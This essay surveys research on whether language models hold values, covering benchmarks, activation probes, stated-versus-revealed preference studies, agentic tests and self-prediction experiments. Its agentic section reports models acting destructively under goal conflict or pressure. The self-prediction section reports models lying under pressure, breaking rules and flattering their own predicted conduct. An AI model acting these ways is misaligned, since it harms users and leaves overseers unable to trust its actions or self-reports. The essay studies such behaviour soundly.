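A model that acts for people also has to work out what those people value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pick up on a user's values or on surface features that happen to accompany them. Drawing on Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, it defines deep values as things people want to want on reflection, such as justice, and shallow preferences as things people simply want, such as one accent over another.

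In the examples a model sees, the two always go together. Suppose an invented user keeps choosing between AI assistants, and every time picks one that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. Let *v*₁ stand for avoiding harm, *v*₂ for justice, *s*₁ for formal language and *s*₂ for informal language. Every example then has the form

(*v*₁, *s*₁) preferred to (*v*₂, *s*₂)

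The test swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose (*v*₁, *s*₂), which keeps the value, or (*v*₂, *s*₁), which keeps the style. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would give 0.50.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. They usually predicted that the user would keep using formal language and give up on avoiding harm. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may do better.

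It isn't obvious that these predictions were mistakes. "The user cares about avoiding harm" and "the user likes formal language" explain every example equally well, so by Bayes' rule

P(value | examples) / P(style | examples) = P(value) / P(style)

The examples don't change the odds, so adding more can't help. The average score was about 0.30 whether models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples. The score therefore mostly measures what models assume about people before seeing the examples. To know whether that assumption is wrong, we would want to see people make the same guess. But Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to predict choices only after telling them which value the user preferred, and 91% of those predictions followed that value.

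One follow-up experiment avoided this problem by telling the models to go by the user's underlying value, so that there was a right answer. The average rose only to 0.33. Models did well when the researchers also told them which value each option expressed, so they could apply a value once it was named but had trouble identifying it from a series of choices.

The benchmark classifies concerns as deep based on their content, but Watson thought content couldn't settle this. For example, a butler might care intensely about formal address and avoid harm only out of habit. The results also concern how well a model understands somebody else's values. A model could miss a user's concern about harm and still be careful not to cause any.

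### Inside the model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that detects one concept in them. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model that can explain a value in the abstract also uses it in particular cases. They studied six small open models and ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and courage.

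Each probe was trained only on abstract passages, such as explanations of what curiosity is. It was then applied to written reasoning about decisions and to stories that express a value without naming it, like one about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In every model, the probes responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about the others, so what they learned from the abstract passages carried over to events and choices.

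To find out whether these representations affect what a model does, the researchers altered them. If **x** is the model's activation at some point and **w** is the direction that the probe detects, they replaced

**x** with **x** + α*k***w**

where *k* adjusts for the length of **w** and α sets the strength of the change. Raising α for equality made a model more likely to judge that an event involved equality, and more likely to choose the action that favoured it. Lowering α did the reverse. But neither change affected its judgements about abstract passages.

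Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model. They also mention that the result may come from the choice of test passages. Nearly all the abstract passages were plainly relevant or plainly irrelevant to a value, which left little room for a change, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut cases from the concrete tests. A fair comparison would need abstract passages that a model finds as hard to classify as the concrete ones.

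The experiment shows that a representation of a value can influence a decision, but not that the model has the value, since a con man can understand honesty without valuing it. The ten "values" also include satiety and rest. Because the method works on the desire for rest just as it works on integrity, it can't distinguish values from desires.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* starts from choices instead of definitions, which brings it closer to what moves a model. The researchers trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would pick, and found a direction in the activations that tracks the model's preferences even as prompts and situations change them. But a similar signal in the unwilling addict's brain would track his craving, so researchers would still need to find something in the model that corresponds to approval.

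### Stated values and choices

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the choices it makes in detailed scenarios. In many studies, though, the scenario is a multiple-choice question, so the "revealed" choice is closer to a narrow claim about values than to behaviour.

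*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their choices. The models completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and then answered 15,000 questions about situations people had described on Reddit. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices averaged only 0.32. For 47 people who took a shorter version, it was 0.41.

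On these figures, models are almost as consistent as people, though neither is very consistent. But the choices may reflect the options more than anybody's values. Any two models chose almost exactly the same mix of values, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, and the average of the 47 people was almost the same too. If the kind action is usually better advice than the ambitious one, a sensible adviser will recommend it whichever value matters most to them.

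Part of the gap could also come from comparing general questions with particular acts, which lowers correlations in people too. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reduced this mismatch by basing its scenarios on the questionnaire's own statements, but self-reports still predicted choices poorly across 25 models and four personality traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-reports with people's ratings of their behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.09. Even with the noise in the ratings, the correlation could have reached at least 0.55. For instance, the raters largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models that described themselves as guarded were, if anything, rated slightly less so.

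The size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that most studies force a model to choose between two values even if it has no clear preference. When models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, the preferences they still expressed matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. But when they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many repeatedly answered that it depends or that the options were equally good, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. So some of the apparent inconsistency comes from making models rank values when they have no clear preference.

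### Models that act

The gap between a model's moral judgement and its behaviour matters more when the model can send emails or move money. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, concludes that this gap widens sharply once models work as agents. In stress tests, some models that had done well on moral questions acted destructively when their goals conflicted or someone pressured them.

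*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder version in three games that set a player's own payoff against other interests. When asked directly about their preferences, the models seemed more concerned for others and for the environment than they did when they played. Because a selfish move could be a mistake, the researchers estimated both what a model prefers and how imperfectly it acts on those preferences. This is a sensible response to the difficulty of interpreting Anna's lie, but it works only with some assumption about what mistakes look like, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for people.

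*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks in simulated workplaces and other settings. Each task contained a conflict between two values that the instructions didn't mention, and a judge scored everything the model did during the task. When the researchers turned the same tasks into multiple-choice questions, the models showed quite different priorities from those they had shown as agents.

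Priorities also changed with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. Switching harnesses often changed a model's scores as much as switching to another company's model did.

Such results are hard to compare. For example, 13 of the 14 agents ranked privacy last or second to last in one set of everyday values, but *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which asked models to decide 3,000 dilemmas, had found that they generally gave privacy high priority. The two studies used different models and different lists of values, so the difference may not come from models acting as agents. Reading only one of the studies could leave someone confident but wrong about how much language models value privacy.

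If values are whatever moves an agent to act, these results suggest that a model has no single set of values, and that we should attribute values to the model and its harness together. If values are endorsed desires, a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a change in values. A lawyer who is combative in court and gentle at home may value the same things in both places, and understand why each calls for different behaviour. These scores don't show whether a model has anything like that understanding.

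### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models will work for the outcomes they say they prefer. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between many pairs of outcomes. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest 94% of the time on average. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiments, most preferences were sensible, such as saving more lives over fewer, but others were disturbing, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

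For an imaginary competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

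The models could have done better. When the researchers stressed how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time. Entries were worse when the prize would fund something harmful than when there was no prize. So the models responded to what the prompt said about consequences, but not to their own rankings.

If desiring an outcome means being disposed to bring it about, the rankings don't reveal values or even desires, or at least none strong enough to make the models write better essays. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though the harmful prizes came from the same imaginary sponsor and did have an effect.

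Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and were reflected in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice is a lot like stating a preference, so it isn't surprising that the two agree. Refusing a request is better evidence that a preference makes a practical difference.

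### Asking a model about itself

A model's statement that it values honesty would be weak evidence that it does, even if nobody had found a gap between such statements and behaviour. Developers want their assistants to be honest and to describe themselves as honest, and they can reward the description directly. Suppose training makes a model say "I value honesty" with a probability of 0.99 if it values honesty and 0.98 if it doesn't. The statement then multiplies the odds that the model values honesty by only 0.99/0.98 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1.19 for Anna's statement. Parents also teach children to say that they value honesty, but they can't adjust that statement in isolation, and children soon learn from their friends' reactions to lying too.

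*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether twelve model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict their own behaviour. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model behaved this way in various conditions and asked the model to predict the rates. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any school subject, but its actual rate varied by subject.

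They also asked models about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers and behaviour were better guides.

| What the researchers used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
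| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact items | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

A model that has seen the test items can partly predict behaviour, but asking it about itself adds nothing to the prediction. Its answers fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. Asking about "you" mainly made the estimates more favourable. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models were no better at predicting their own behaviour.

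Blandfort and Pawar think models learn what AI assistants are generally like from text about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

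Models' self-descriptions are still somewhat informative. Someone who knows nothing about AI assistants can learn from them what assistants are generally like, just as a stranger in Lena's town could learn about local tastes from anyone at a picnic. Models also did better when Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour (a correlation of 0.22 instead of 0.04), perhaps because a comparison doesn't require a model to admit to anything. After allowing for how other models behaved, a model that had seen the items still predicted its own behaviour slightly (a correlation of 0.12), though that could reflect careful reading of the items more than self-knowledge.

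A model's choices in hypothetical cases seem to reveal more about its values than its self-descriptions do. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, the priorities that models revealed in dilemmas predicted risky behaviour on a separate test. Asking a chatbot what it would write to several people with bad business plans is therefore a better way to learn whether it will flatter Anna's sister than asking whether it values honesty, and sending it the plans is better still.

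### Endorsed values and trained tendencies

Something a model learned in training can still be one of its values. Lena got her love of yellow cherries from her neighbours, and most people learned to value honesty from somebody else. A model can also hold a value when every chatbot gives the same answer. If everyone in a town says they love cherries, hearing it from Lena tells us little about her in particular, but she may still love them. Blandfort and Pawar's results show that a model's self-description is poor evidence about that model, but they don't settle what it values.

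A model's approval of honesty counts as an endorsed value only if it affects more than the model's statements of approval. The unwilling addict, for example, stays away from parties where there will be drugs. A model that tends to flatter but values honesty might notice flattery in its own drafts and remove it, even when nobody has mentioned honesty. Correcting a single draft could be just another trained habit, but that would be harder to believe if the model did the same in unfamiliar tasks, where removing the flattery made the user like the answer less.

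Researchers could run a version of the removal test by letting a model choose the training examples for its successor. They could show it pairs of replies to people who are proud of bad work, with one honest reply and one flattering reply in each pair. If the model usually writes the flattering kind but picks the honest kind for its successor, its inclination conflicts with what it approves of, much as the addict's does. But the model might only be guessing what its developers want, so the researchers could tell it that the developers would like warmer replies and see whether it still chooses honesty or at least argues for it.

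Resisting such pressure would be evidence that the value is robust in Sayre-McCord and Smith's sense. Existing models may not resist it well. Dong and colleagues gave agents written "skills", files of instructions in the harness, that told them to rank five moral values in an unfamiliar order. In the best harness for each of three models, an average of 3.7 of the five values moved to exactly the rank requested. But an assistant that follows its operator's priorities may be behaving as its developers intended, and may even value doing so. The experiment would provide stronger evidence if the new order required something the model had said it would never do.

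To test whether a model's description of itself reflects its values or only repeats its training, researchers could train one copy on honest replies to users, leaving out everything it says about itself, and another copy only on statements that it values honesty. If the first copy began to approve of honesty and to choose honest examples for training its successor, its approval would be evidence of more than memorisation. If the second copy kept praising bad business plans, that would show that its statements about honesty are weak evidence of its values on their own. Training on those statements might also make the second copy more honest, because language models learn by imitating people, and people who say they value honesty often try to be honest.
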